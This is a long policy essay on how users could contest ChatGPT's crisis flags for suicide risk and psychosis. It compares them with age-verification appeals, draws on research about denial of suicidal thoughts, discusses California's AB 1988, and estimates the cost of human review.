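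Misjudging a user's age can also make a wrong judgement about a crisis more serious. OpenAI's 2025 plan for under-18s said the company might involve the police in rare cases of acute distress. A few weeks earlier, the company had said it wasn't referring self-harm cases to law enforcement.

Not everyone can appeal an age prediction. In January, OpenAI promised that wrongly classified users would "always have a fast, simple way" to confirm their age. According to its help page, OpenAI now offers verification only for some accounts, but it doesn't explain which. Adults can verify at any time if a new prediction has moved them out of the adult version, but others have to check whether they have the option. A fault in the phone apps shows the "Verify age" button to people who can't use it, so OpenAI suggests checking by opening the verification page in a web browser.

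Some users must complete a separate age check by a deadline. OpenAI's *My account was deactivated because I didn't verify my age in time* explains how to recover an account after missing the deadline. Processing can take a few days, and the user may not get a confirmation email straight away.

### How well the appeal works

There is little public evidence on how well age prediction or its appeals work. OpenAI's announcements of age prediction in January and the teen version in August included no error rate and no figures on how many adults appeal or succeed. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that "more than a few" adult subscribers had been placed in the teen version, which shows that the mistake happens but not how often.

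Counting successful appeals would miss many of the adults wrongly judged to be teens, because some won't appeal. One Reddit user quoted by TechRadar planned to cancel their subscription if OpenAI asked for a selfie. Another called the system a "great way to force people to upload selfies". An adult who refuses stays in the teen version or leaves, and either way OpenAI never learns that its prediction was wrong.

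Appeals are also harder for people without an accepted ID, which must show the user's full name, date of birth and photo. They can often use a selfie instead, but this replaces one estimate of their age with another, and a 19-year-old who looks 16 may fail both. In Italy, where Persona may ask for both a selfie and an ID, someone without an ID may have no way to appeal.

The check itself can also be hard to complete. *Help with age verification*, a post on AppleVis, a website for blind and low-vision users of Apple products, describes the writer's attempt to verify their age for Claude. They needed a second device to scan a code and had only a school laptop. They got through because they had enough sight to find the code on the screen.

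The clearest warning is a 2025 breach at Discord, a chat service popular with gamers, in which an intruder broke into a customer support system and tried to extort a ransom. Discord's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025) reported that the breach may have exposed photos of about 70,000 users' government IDs, which a contractor had been using to review age appeals. According to SecurityWeek, Discord named the contractor as 5CA, 5CA said none of its systems were involved, and the hackers claimed to have more than two million ID photos.

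The people whose IDs leaked had submitted them to settle a question about their age, so the appeal itself exposed them to this harm. Deleting the IDs quickly would have reduced the harm. Fortune (2026) reported that in a later, small test of Persona, Discord allowed the information to be stored for up to seven days. ChatGPT has the same limit. Even with that limit, a service that made 10,000 checks a day could be storing up to 70,000 people's documents when a thief broke in.

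### How Claude handles the same problem

Anthropic allows only adults to use Claude, so there is no teen version for an account that seems to belong to a minor. The table compares the two procedures, and its right-hand column is based on Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude*.

| | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| What happens on suspicion | Teen protections; the account stays active | Anthropic disables the account |
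| Notice | Email and a prompt in the app | Email with a verification link |
| Proof | Selfie, ID or both, through Persona | Selfie, ID or a digital ID app, through Yoti |
| What the company receives | Date of birth or an age estimate | Pass or fail |
| When the checker deletes the evidence | Within seven days | As soon as it has checked the user's age |
| After a successful check | Adult service and no more age prediction | Anthropic reinstates the account |

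Claude's appeal is better for privacy, since Anthropic learns only whether the person passed. When OpenAI rolled out age prediction, TechRadar reported that Persona would also give OpenAI only a yes or no, but OpenAI now says it receives a date of birth or an age estimate. ChatGPT's appeal gives users more certainty afterwards, because Anthropic doesn't promise on its help page to stop checking the age of someone who has passed.

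An adult whom Anthropic wrongly suspects of being a minor loses the whole service until they verify their age, but at least they can't overlook the mistake. Suspending the service would be a terrible response to a crisis flag, because it would cut off someone who might be suicidal mid-conversation. The chatbot would have to keep answering while the user appealed, as ChatGPT does when a user appeals its age prediction.

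YouTube also estimates users' ages and lets adults verify theirs with an ID, a selfie or a credit card in their own name, according to Android Authority. With a card, people don't have to show their face or an ID, though many users apparently dislike that option too.

### Five features of the age appeal

The age appeal works, when it does, because of five features. Only one of them applies fully to crises.

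| Feature | Age | Suicidal intent | Psychosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible status | In the account settings | Possible | Possible, with careful wording |
| Stable fact | An adult stays an adult | Can change within minutes | Can come and go |
| Outside proof | ID | Weak, because it relies on the person's own account | Sometimes, from a clinician or the police |
| Yes-or-no answer | Over 18 or not | Possible to define, hard to apply | Hard to define and to apply |
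| Lasting result | No more age prediction | Dangerous | Dangerous |

A company can show users that a flag exists without solving any of the other problems, because it can do so whether or not the flag is right. But showing a crisis flag takes more care than showing an age category. If a partner glanced at the novelist's settings, "Possible suicide risk" could start an argument or give an abusive partner something to use, while "18 or older" would cause no trouble. The setting would also have to show what the flag was about, because a crisis flag alone doesn't make clear what the user has to prove, as a wrong age category does.

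The most important difference is that adulthood is permanent while a crisis can pass, so an age appeal can rely on outside proof and produce a lasting result. A five-year-old passport is still good evidence that its holder is an adult, but a five-year-old statement that someone wasn't suicidal is almost no evidence of their current state. Even a fast appeal would have this problem, because a suicidal crisis could begin or end in the few days that OpenAI may need to process a compulsory age check. Psychosis often lasts longer, so an assessment of it may stay relevant for longer, though not indefinitely.

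An ID is good evidence of age because someone with no interest in the dispute issued it before the dispute began, and because a minor can't easily get one that says they are an adult. A minor could borrow a brother's licence, but Persona checks that the selfie matches the photo. The novelist could ask a psychiatrist for a letter, but the psychiatrist would have to rely largely on what the novelist said about their own thoughts, so a person hiding a suicide plan might get the same letter.

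A psychiatrist's letter is stronger evidence when the chatbot suspects psychosis, because a psychiatrist can observe how the person reasons and, with permission, talk to relatives. A user who says strangers are following them might have even better evidence, such as a police report. That would be a good reason for a chatbot to stop treating the stalking as imaginary, although it wouldn't strictly rule out a delusion. Psychiatrists have long recognised that a true belief can be delusional, as when a man has a delusional conviction that his wife is unfaithful and she happens to be.

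If a company accepted psychiatric letters and police reports as evidence in these appeals, a leak like that of Discord users' IDs would expose more than names and dates of birth. Users could avoid that risk only by accepting the chatbot's mistake.

The lack of a yes-or-no answer is a smaller obstacle than it seems. Maturity is also a matter of degree, and legislators drew the line at 18. Clinicians draw lines for suicide risk too. In a study described below, researchers classed someone as at high acute risk if they had a strong intention to die and couldn't keep themselves safe. It is harder to tell which side of the line a person is on, because that again depends mostly on their answers.

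The novelist would probably like the permanence of a successful age appeal best, but it is the feature a company should be least willing to offer for crisis flags. An adult who has verified their age can't become a minor again, so ending the predictions does no harm. If the novelist won a permanent exemption from crisis flags in March and became suicidal in June, ChatGPT would not act on the signs because of a decision that had been right in March.

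### What a denial proves

Without a document to prove they are not in crisis, the novelist may have only their own word. Doctors have long had to decide how much weight to give such a denial.

*Risk Factors Proximate to Suicide and Suicide Risk Assessment* (2018) examined the records of 157 patients who died by suicide. Two-thirds had denied suicidal thoughts when a clinician last asked, and half of those who denied them died within two days. Their recorded diagnoses, symptoms and circumstances were much like those of patients who had admitted suicidal thoughts, so the denial didn't identify a safer group.

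Obegi (2021), in *How Common is Recent Denial of Suicidal Ideation*, reviewed 22 papers and found a somewhat lower figure. About half of the people who died by suicide, and about 30% of those who attempted it, had denied suicidal thoughts in the week or month before.

Another often-quoted figure comes from *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues, 2019), which pooled 71 studies and found that about 60% of people who died by suicide hadn't expressed suicidal thoughts at an earlier assessment. That assessment often took place years before the death. Many of these people may have answered truthfully and become suicidal later, so the figure doesn't measure how many lied.

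People who hide suicidal thoughts often do so out of fear. According to Psychiatric News' *Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It* (2021), people who had attempted suicide told researchers that they feared shame, stigma and being sent to hospital. *When the clinician becomes the manager* cites a survey of psychotherapy clients in which 70% of those who had concealed suicidal thoughts feared practical consequences, chiefly involuntary hospitalisation. Nearly half said they would be more open if that threat were reduced.

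Knorr and Ammerman (2025), in *Suicide Risk Management in Ecological Momentary Assessment*, studied something much like a crisis flag that prompts someone to step in. People with recent suicidal thoughts answered short surveys on their phones three times a day for 30 days. If someone reported active suicidal thoughts of at least moderate intensity, a researcher tried to call them within 12 hours. Afterwards, 48 of 81 participants said they had understated or hidden their suicidal thoughts in the surveys. When asked what would have made them more comfortable, some said they wanted to be able to opt out of the calls, and others wanted to know more about what would trigger one.

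An appeal would also give users an incentive to hide that they are in danger. If "I'm fine" restores normal service and "I'm not" leads to a call or an alert, some people in danger will say they're fine. OpenAI could get more honest answers by promising not to alert anyone because of what a user said in an appeal, but it would then have to keep that promise even when someone admitted to planning suicide that night.

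The conversation might still help. When participants in the phone study were having more suicidal thoughts than usual, those thoughts increased less afterwards if the participants had spoken or exchanged messages with a researcher. The researchers didn't assign the calls at random, so people who picked up may have differed from those who didn't.

### A worked example

These studies mostly start with people who were suicidal and ask how many denied it. A company deciding an appeal starts with a denial and wants to know whether the user is in danger. The answer also depends on how many flagged users are safe and how many of those deny being suicidal, which is presumably nearly all.

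Let *p* be the share of flagged users who are truly at risk, *a* the share of those who would deny it, and *b* the share of the others who would. After a denial, the chance that the user is at risk is:

(*p* × *a*) ÷ [*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*]

In one of the earlier scenarios for ChatGPT, 43% of flags were false, so 57% of flagged users were truly at risk. Suppose that 60% of them would deny it, in line with the phone study, and that 98% of the others would. Among 1,000 flagged users:

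- 570 are at risk, of whom 342 deny it.
- 430 are not at risk, of whom about 421 deny it.

That makes about 763 denials, 342 of them from people at risk. A denial therefore only lowers the chance that a user is at risk from 57% to about 45%, which is hardly enough to justify switching off a safeguard. An admission would be much stronger evidence, because 228 of the roughly 237 people who don't deny being at risk, or 96%, are at risk.

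The result depends heavily on how accurate the flags were in the first place.

| Share of flags that are false | Chance of risk before a denial | Chance of risk after a denial |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 93% | 89% |
| 43% | 57% | 45% |
| 67% | 33% | 23% |

A user's denial can therefore decide a case only if the company already had good reason to doubt the flag. A denial alone would lower the chance of risk from 57% to 10% only if no more than about 8% of people at risk would deny it. Every study above suggests that far more would. Asking again wouldn't help much, because someone who hid a plan once would probably hide it again.

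The company might have reason to trust the original chat over the appeal. In one of the studies Obegi reviewed, nearly 60% of people who had reported suicidal thoughts in an app denied them on the phone less than a day later, according to Psychiatric News. People may be franker with software than with a person who can act on what they hear. A user who told ChatGPT about a plan and later told a reviewer it was a joke might well have been more honest in the chat.

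But the novelist can offer more than a denial, such as eleven earlier chapters about the same character. Suppose that half of the flagged users who are not at risk could produce similar evidence, and that only 5% of those at risk could. Among the same 1,000 people, 215 safe users and about 29 at-risk users could produce it, so the chance of risk in this group would be about 12%. Half is a generous estimate, since most wrongly flagged people aren't novelists. Novelists can also be suicidal. The chapters are better evidence than typing "I'm fine", which anyone can do, because a person in danger would seldom have them.

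### When disagreement counts as a symptom

A user flagged for psychosis faces an additional problem, because the company might treat the objection itself as a sign of illness.

Clinicians use the word "insight" for a person's awareness that they are ill, that certain experiences are symptoms and that they need treatment. Many people with psychosis sincerely believe that nothing is wrong, whereas someone who falsely denies suicidal thoughts usually knows the truth. A promise of no consequences might persuade someone to admit to a suicide plan, but it can't make them report a delusion they don't recognise as one.

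But a person can lack insight into an illness only if they have one. A psychiatrist who has diagnosed psychosis on other grounds can reasonably attribute a patient's denial to poor insight. If a company used the denial to support the diagnosis, it would be reasoning in a circle. It would treat the flag as confirmed whether the person agreed with it or not.

The company may give a user's denial of illness almost no weight, but basic probability rules out counting it against the user. If a denial makes illness more likely, the absence of a denial must make it less likely, because the two possibilities must average out to the original estimate. A denial could count in favour of a flag only if ill people denied being ill more often than healthy people do, and nearly all healthy people deny it. Suppose 95% of users with psychosis would deny it and 99% of the others would. With the same 57% starting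 point, a denial lowers the chance of psychosis to 56%.

A reviewer can learn more from how a user argues than from the fact that the user disagrees. If the user says the reviewer is part of the plot, for example, that may be evidence of a crisis. But someone who really is being followed by strangers, and has already failed to convince the police, may also sound suspicious and angry.

The best-known account of people caught in this trap is David Rosenhan's *On Being Sane in Insane Places*, published in *Science* in 1973. Rosenhan, a psychologist, reported that he and seven other healthy people went to psychiatric hospitals and said they heard voices saying words such as "thud". All were admitted, and then behaved normally. They stayed 19 days on average, and most left with a diagnosis of schizophrenia "in remission". Some staff apparently treated ordinary behaviour as part of the illness.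 For example, a nurse recorded that one visitor "engages in writing behavior".

Rosenhan's study is now weak evidence for any argument. The psychiatrist Robert Spitzer objected in 1975 that doctors had good reason to admit people who reported hearing voices, and that the rare label "in remission" showed they had noticed the patients' recovery. In *The Great Pretender* (2019), the journalist Susannah Cahalan compared Rosenhan's account with his hospital record and found that he had told the doctors about much more than hearing a few odd words, including suicidal thoughts. She could trace only two of the other participants, and Rosenhan had left one of them out of the results after that participant had a good experience in hospital.

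Neither the logical problem nor the practical one depends on Rosenhan's data, though. The practical problem is that a label can change how people read everything that follows. A reviewer who opens a case marked "possible delusion" may see a long, detailed appeal as further evidence of delusion, when the same appeal without the label might look like the work of a careful person with a complaint.

### What an appeal could still decide

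The comparison with age so far assumes that an appeal has to establish the user's state of mind. An appeal could instead settle the narrower question of whether the chatbot interpreted the text correctly. The novelist would ask the reviewer to decide only whether the plan in the chapter is a character's or the novelist's own.

An appeal about what a user wrote shares most of the features that make age appeals work. The evidence already exists and won't change, and a reviewer who has never met the user can read it. "Does this passage say that the user plans to kill themselves?" usually has a yes-or-no answer, which will still be right next year. Byun and colleagues found that experts can agree closely on signs of suicidal thoughts. Agreeing on signs of delusions would be harder.

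If the novelist won the appeal, the company would withdraw the flag on that chapter and anything based on the flag, such as a safety summary that attributed the character's plan to the novelist. The company wouldn't certify that the novelist was safe or ignore what they wrote later.

That limit also addresses the most obvious objection, that a suicidal person could win an appeal by describing a real plan as fiction. Some would, but they would gain much less than from a permanent exemption, because ChatGPT could still respond to the next message that pointed to danger. The reviewer could also reject an appeal that offered only the word "story".

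A narrow appeal would give the novelist only limited relief, because they would have to appeal again if chapter 13 set off another flag. An adult who verifies their age has to do it only once.

It would help other users less. The nurse could successfully contest a flag that read "the user plans an overdose", but not one that read only "asks about lethal doses". The outcome would therefore depend on the company's wording, which is another reason to let users see the flag.

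Someone with long-standing passive suicidal thoughts would lose an appeal against a flag labelled "expresses suicidal thoughts", because the flag would be correct. They may still be right that a helpline number in every reply is no use to them, but that is a dispute about how ChatGPT should respond to the flag.

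## Ways to correct a crisis flag

An appeal with only one possible outcome would fail many of the people who used it, because they want different things. Someone who accepts that a flag is correct but is tired of helpline numbers wants the numbers to stop, while the novelist wants the flag removed. Neither change would help a user whose sister still believes a mistaken alert.

### Three remedies

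A company can do three things about a disputed flag:

- Withdraw the flag, which means marking it as wrong and removing anything the system based on it, such as a safety summary.
- Restore the service by giving the user back the model, answer or conversation they lost, even if the flag stands.
- Repair the consequences, for instance by telling an alerted relative that the alert was mistaken.

OpenAI can make any of these corrections without making the others. ChatGPT could give the novelist good notes on the death scene while a summary describing the novelist as suicidal stayed in use. Or OpenAI could delete the summary but leave the novelist's sister believing the alert.

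Restoring the service is often the easiest correction, because nobody has to decide whether the user is safe. A student who really is planning to kill herself might also tell ChatGPT that her messages come from a story, because she wants it to stop asking about her. If ChatGPT discusses pacing with both her and the novelist, leaves out details of methods and keeps checking for signs of danger, the novelist gets nearly everything they asked for and the student gets nothing that makes her plan easier. This doesn't work for the nurse, who needs the details that would be dangerous to someone else.

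A correction sent to a relative can also do harm. If a reviewer believed the student's story and told her brother that the alert was a mistake, he might stop checking on her. The company should tell a relative only what it has established, such as that the flagged passage comes from a novel, and add that it doesn't know how the user is doing. The novelist should see the message before the company sends it, because they may not have told their sister about the book.

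### Six designs

The table compares six ways of reaching these remedies. The speeds are rough estimates.

| Design | What the user must know | What the user must prove | Speed | Risk for someone in danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context in the chat | That a reply seems to misread them | Nothing | Seconds | A false story may work |
| Human review that hears the user | That a flag exists and what it claims | That the text doesn't support it | An hour to several days | The reviewer may believe a lie |
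| Automatic expiry | Nothing | Nothing | Fixed in advance | Protection may end before the crisis does |
| Preferences recorded in advance | That the setting exists | Nothing at the time | Immediate | An old choice may not suit tonight |
| Clinician's statement | What the flag claims | A professional's view of their condition | Days to weeks | The statement goes out of date |
| Outside dispute body | That the company has refused to change a flag | That the company was wrong | Weeks to months | Small, if safeguards stay on meanwhile |

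The quickest way to correct a crisis flag is to supply context in the chat. A novelist might write, "This is chapter 12, and the man who dies is the narrator's brother," and the next reply may be back to normal. But if another model has already written a safety summary, the company needs a way to pass the explanation on, or the same mistake could recur the next week. A student who really is in crisis could type a similar sentence, so ChatGPT should treat the explanation as evidence, not proof, and keep reading what follows.

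Human review makes sense when a flag has lasting effects or someone outside the chat may hear about it. The reviewer should hear from the user because the decisive evidence is often outside the flagged messages, such as in earlier chapters of the user's story. Gaggle's reviewers forwarded many false alarms from schools after seeing little more than a screenshot. OpenAI aims to complete its Trusted Contact reviews in under an hour, which suggests that fast review is possible, at least for a small number of cases. If the messages do describe a plan for self-harm, the reviewer should be able to offer the user help as well as reject the appeal.

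Automatic expiry is the only one of the six that helps people who never learn of a flag. But it doesn't correct a false summary, which keeps its full effect until it expires. The right period is also hard to choose. In the Sona study, 38 of 83 people still reported thoughts of death or self-harm after 30 days, and a 30-day limit would have ended their protection unless they had written something new that raised another flag. A company could stop giving guarded replies within days but keep a record of an explicit plan for longer. It should also restart the expiry period only when the user writes something new that is itself a warning sign. Otherwise, an old summary could cause ChatGPT to misread an innocent message as a warning sign, and the summary would be renewed.

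Preferences recorded in advance resemble psychiatric advance directives, in which people state while they are well how they want to be treated if a crisis later affects their judgement. A user with long-standing passive suicidal thoughts might write, "I know the helplines. Ask me whether tonight is different." The chatbot would still flag the user, but its response would suit them better. The novelist could ask ChatGPT to check whether a scene is fiction before assuming it is about them.

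A chatbot company can't easily tell whether someone was well when they filled in the setting, and the student might fill it in an hour before she means to act. As a safeguard, the company could apply requests for more protection at once and requests for less only after a week. Even then, ChatGPT should always respond to an explicit plan, and the preference should affect only how it does so. The drawback of the delay is that the novelist would get another week of unwanted questions.

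A clinician's statement is more useful in disputes about a person's condition than in disputes about a text, and many people have no clinician to ask. A 2025 California bill on social media offers a loose precedent. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it would entitle licensed mental health professionals to expedited review when they report threats on the largest platforms, and would require a person to handle reports of severe risk. But those professionals would be asking a company to act against a danger, whereas a clinician writing on behalf of a flagged user is usually asking it to relax a safeguard, and the patient loses protection if the clinician is wrong.

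The letter might do more good if it covered how the chatbot should respond and left open whether the patient is at risk. A psychiatrist could write that repeated helpline numbers distress a patient and that a direct question works better. The advice should still apply only for a limited time.

An outside dispute body would be too slow to save one evening's work, and a safety summary might expire before the body ruled on it. It would be more useful to a writer whose chapters all raise flags, or to someone whose family received an alert that the company refuses to correct. The company would have to keep the disputed record but stop using it in chats, and the novelist would have to let another group of strangers read the manuscript. The student would lose little as long as ChatGPT kept its safeguards on until the body ruled.

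### California's AB 1988

California legislators have considered making human review compulsory. Among the chatbot bills they list, Gluck and Fryc (2026), in *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*, mark only California's AB 1988 as requiring a "crisis interruption pause". Assembly Member Gail Pellerin introduced it in February 2026. In her original version, a chatbot that detected a second sign of crisis would have paused for 20 minutes, with no human involved. An amendment of 14 April replaced this with a pause that only a human could end, and that was the final version, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *AB 1988* (2026). It would have worked as follows:

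1. The operator's monitoring system detects a "credible crisis expression". This is a user's statement that reasonably indicates, in context, an intent or desire to harm themselves or others.
2. The chatbot immediately tells the user that it has detected one and shows the contact details of the 988 helpline. It also warns that another within 72 hours will start a pause.
3. If the system detects another in that time, the chatbot stops conversing. It tells the user that the pause will last until a human has reviewed the chat.
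4. A moderator who works for the operator reads the expression in context, decides what to do and records the reasons.

The moderator would have followed a policy written and published by the operator, which had to cover ending the pause, suspending or cancelling the account, and notifying "any appropriate contacts or authorities". After the review, a user who had only pasted in two chapters could therefore have regained access to the chatbot, lost the account or been visited by the police.

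The warning in the second step would have given a flagged user much better notice than OpenAI promises in ChatGPT's documentation. Suppose the novelist moved to California, pasted in the death scene on Monday and got the warning. They would have known that they had been flagged, roughly for what, and what would happen next, so they could have explained the scene before pasting in the funeral on Wednesday.

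The student would have learned from the same warning what not to say, and could have kept talking by avoiding any explicit statement for three days. The bill also counted expressions regardless of how serious they were, so it would have required only a warning the first time she described a detailed plan for that night, but a pause for someone who twice wrote a vaguer sentence about wanting to hurt themselves.

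The bill didn't guarantee the user a say in the review. The moderator didn't have to ask the user anything, consider an explanation, disclose the recorded reasons or allow an appeal. The bill required the chatbot to stop replying but didn't forbid the user to type, so the novelist might have typed "these are chapters 12 and 13" and hoped that the moderator would read it. An operator could have chosen to promise more in its own policy.

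During a pause, the bill would have barred the operator from giving the user "any diagnosis, labeling, or assessment of the user's risk levels". This would have protected the student from being told she was high-risk when nobody was there to talk to her about it. Read literally, it would also have stopped the operator from telling the novelist that they seemed safe. The operator could still have discussed the text, for example by saying that it now read the passage as fiction, and the ban would have ended with the pause. The novelist could therefore have received a useful explanation, but the bill didn't entitle them to one.

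The review would have restored the service without necessarily withdrawing the flag. The bill required the operator to document every credible crisis expression it detected but had no procedure for marking one as mistaken. It also did not require the operator to correct a message it had already sent to a relative.

From January 2028, operators would have reported these records for the previous year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, without personal information. The reports would also have covered the length and conditions of each pause and any action the operator took, giving more detail than the count of helpline referrals that California already requires. The share of pauses that ended without further action would not have been an error rate, because a moderator might have ended a pause either because the text was fiction or because someone who had been in real danger was now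 with a friend.

California's Board of Behavioral Sciences, which licenses therapists, supported the bill but had doubts about the review. According to the board's *AB 1988* (2026), its staff asked Pellerin's office whether moderators should be trained in suicide response and why the bill used 72 hours. They also asked for a time limit, because a pause could last as long as the wait for a moderator. The bill's findings refer to crisis counselling research in which "time-based pauses" reduced emotional intensity. That research gives some support to a 20-minute pause, but less to one that lasts until the following afternoon.

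The lack of a time limit would also have weakened the right to sue. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1988* (2026), existing law, which would have applied to this bill, lets someone injured by a violation claim their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. An operator that never reviewed a pause would probably have violated the bill, but one that took two days, or read the chapter carefully and misjudged it, might not have.

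Opponents objected to both the bill's scope and its method. The California Assembly's *AB 1988* (2026), a floor analysis, quotes a broadband trade group that wanted a narrower definition of companion chatbots, focused on products that simulate a lasting relationship. That definition could have excluded ChatGPT from the bill, whereas the privacy committee's analysis treats ChatGPT and Gemini as possible companion chatbots.

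The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, objected that the definition of a crisis expression could capture speech by people who weren't in crisis, and that human review could threaten the privacy of users who discuss sensitive topics (CCIA, 2026). The industry has an obvious interest in avoiding the cost, but both problems could have affected the novelist. A human reviewer could have read the unpublished chapters without asking, whereas in an ordinary appeal the novelist chooses to share them.

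AB 1988 did not become law. It passed three Assembly committees without a vote against, then passed the Assembly. In June, Pellerin had three Senate committee hearings cancelled, the last on the 26th. GovBuddy still listed the bill as pending in early July, but *Legislative Update* (Helms, 2026), a 23 July memo to the Board of Behavioral Sciences, reported that it had died in the Senate's privacy committee.

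SB 1119, the new law on parental alerts, doesn't require a pause or a human review. It does require operators to tell children with linked accounts in advance that a parent may hear about signs of danger, according to the text on GovBuddy.

### What makes a review more than a formality

AB 1988 would have put a human in charge of ending the pause. Many people see human review as the natural safeguard. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) analysed submissions on how people should be able to contest algorithmic decisions. Most submissions proposed review processes outside the AI system, similar to those for human decisions, and several explicitly called for a human reviewer.

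In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), the legal scholars Kaminski and Urban argue that people should have an individual right to contest AI decisions, in addition to rules for whole systems. They model this right on due process, the legal tradition of fair procedure. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) lists practical requirements, including notice in plain language, an easy way to file, impartial reconsideration by a set deadline and a duty to respond to substantial points. Without these, according to the paper, people learn from appeals that "process" is a performance.

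An appeal can fail at several points, and Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, distinguishes five. The table applies them to AB 1988.

| Failure | What goes wrong | AB 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Opacity | The person doesn't know the reason | Largely avoided, because of the warning |
| Explanation without evidence | They can't check the reason | The operator needn't say which sentence it means |
| Evidence without a forum | They have nowhere to take their evidence | A moderator decides, but needn't hear from them |
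| Forum without standards | The reviewer can decide as they like | The operator writes its own policy, but must publish it |
| Standards without remedies | Winning changes nothing | The pause can end, but the flag may stay on file |

ChatGPT's safety summaries already fail at the first of these.

A reviewer also needs to know what evidence should change the outcome. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish contesting a decision from what researchers call recourse. In recourse, a person accepts the decision and learns what to change to get a better one next time. Advising the novelist to put "Chapter 12" at the top of every message is recourse. Contesting means showing that the existing flag is wrong. Freiesleben and his co-authors identify three kinds of evidence that should lead an organisation to reverse a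 decision by its own standards:

- Incorrect information about the person. A safety summary that attributes a character's plan to the novelist is an example.
- Overruling evidence that the system neglected, such as the eleven earlier chapters.
- Conflicting results from equally good models. If two of them flag the death scene and two don't, the flag depends on which one the company happened to choose.

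The third kind is less convincing for crisis flags than for loans. If two of four good models classify the student as in danger, a company has good reason to show her a helpline number, because missing her would be much worse than bothering the novelist. Disagreement between models is a better argument against a severe response, such as calling the police, than against a mild one.

The paper's formal definitions help to explain why a reviewer can uphold a flag and still restore the service. Let *p*(*x*) be the chance that a user is in danger given the evidence *x*, and let *τ* be the threshold for a response. The company should respond when:

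*p*(*x*) > *τ*

The company can set a separate threshold for each safeguard. Suppose the chatbot shows a helpline number when the chance that the user is at risk is above 5%, and withholds parts of an answer when it is above 20%. In the worked example for appeals, a denial alone left that chance at about 45%, while evidence like the novelist's earlier chapters lowered it to about 12%. The student, who has only her denial, would still see the helpline number and get a partial answer. The novelist would also see the helpline number but would get the full answer.

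A response can also comply with this rule and be wrong about the person. If the company had seen only the death scene, and that scene alone put the chance of danger at 57%, it was right to respond even though the novelist was safe. Freiesleben and colleagues call such a decision epistemically correct but normatively incorrect. So a reviewer shouldn't reject the novelist's appeal just because the classifier worked as intended. The reviewer has to decide what the company should do now that it has the chapters.

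Stewart proposes letting people test a system by changing the input and seeing whether the result changes. Freiesleben and colleagues are sceptical about relying on such tests. They say the tests can show that a model makes errors on similar cases, but not that this particular decision was wrong. If the flag vanished when the novelist changed the dead man's name, that would suggest a faulty classifier, but it wouldn't show that the plan was fictional. Adding a true chapter heading is different because it gives the system a relevant fact it didn't have.

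The student could use the same tool to find wording that doesn't raise a flag. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) points out that it may not be appropriate for people to interact with the system that judged them. In high-risk fields, Stewart would have licensed representatives handle access. For crisis flags, a reviewer could run the test and tell the user the result in general terms.

Users can't easily tell how much weight a moderator gave to the flag. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) notes that when a human decides with a model's recommendation, the person affected also needs to understand how the human used it. To keep the flag from influencing moderators, the company could have them write down their own judgement before they see the system's. It could also test them by slipping invented cases, already judged by experts, into the queue. If moderators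 upheld nearly all the false flags in these cases, the review would be a formality, even if they recorded their reasons carefully.

A good review should also benefit people who didn't ask for one. *Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, 2022) summarises a framework that includes requests for intervention and tools for outside scrutiny. An earlier version of the framework (Alfrink, 2022) adds feedback from appeals and corrections. Suppose the novelist won the appeal because the classifier had ignored chapter headings. OpenAI could then check other flagged messages that contain chapter headings, including those whose users didn't know they had been flagged.

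### How many reviewers it would take

The obvious practical objection is the number of users. Suppose that each of the roughly 1.2 million people in OpenAI's weekly estimate had one flag, that 1% appealed and that an appeal took ten minutes:

- 1% of 1.2 million is 12,000 appeals a week.
- At ten minutes each, they would take 120,000 minutes, or 2,000 hours.
- At 40 hours a week, that is work for 50 full-time reviewers.

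At $50 an hour, reviewers would cost the company about $5.2 million a year. A company the size of OpenAI could afford that, though the real cost could easily be several times higher. People can't read about suicide for 40 hours a week, and if reviewers managed 30 hours, the company would need 67 of them. It would also need people on duty at night and in many languages, and time for training and second opinions.

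The share of people who appeal matters more than any of these. If 5% did, the company would need 250 reviewers. Better notice would increase the workload, so a company that wanted to save money would have a reason not to provide it. Whether 12,000 appeals is a lot also depends on how accurate the flags are. In the two scenarios for ChatGPT, it would be equivalent to 15% of wrongly flagged users if there were 80,000 wrong flags a week, or 1.5% if there were 800,000.

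Reviews that start automatically take much more staff time. If one in ten of the 1.2 million people triggered a pause like the one in AB 1988, the company would have to conduct 120,000 reviews a week. At ten minutes per review, that would take 500 people, and reviewing every flag would take 5,000. The bill would have applied only in California, so an operator would have needed far fewer reviewers, but it would have needed them immediately, because each user would have been without the chatbot until a reviewer was free.

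In ten minutes, a reviewer can see that a scene has a narrator and a named victim, but can't read eleven chapters and may not be able to assess a user who says that strangers are following them and attaches a police report. A company could let the chat model resolve simple misunderstandings by asking the user about them, and reserve reviewers' time for cases that have lasting effects or involve an alert to someone else. The student would then be more likely to reach a person who had time to talk to her.

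### What appeal statistics would add and hide

A company that heard appeals could publish the results, but they would be easy to misread. Suppose 600 of 1,000 flags are false, 60 people appeal, and 50 of them win.

| Figure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate of appeals | 50 ÷ 60 | 83% |
| Share of flags reversed | 50 ÷ 1,000 | 5% |
| Share of flags that are false | 600 ÷ 1,000 | 60% |

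Neither the 83% nor the 5% measures the error rate, though a critic could quote the first as proof that most flags are wrong, and the company could quote the second as proof that few are. Even if all 50 winners were wrongly flagged, the company would have corrected only 8% of its 600 mistakes.

Outsiders would see only the 1,000 flags, the 60 appeals and the 50 that succeeded. If the reviewers decided every appeal correctly, at least 50 flags were false and at least ten were correct. Nobody examined the other 940, so the error rate could be anywhere from 5% to 99%. Mistakes by the reviewers would widen that range, because the student might be among the 50 people who won their appeals.

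A lower success rate can be a sign of a better process. Suppose a second company also raised 600 false flags out of 1,000, but told users about them and made it easy to appeal. If 400 people appealed and 250 won, its success rate would be 63%, but it would have corrected five times as many flags as the first. A company could also raise its success rate by making its form so tedious that only people with overwhelming evidence would finish it.

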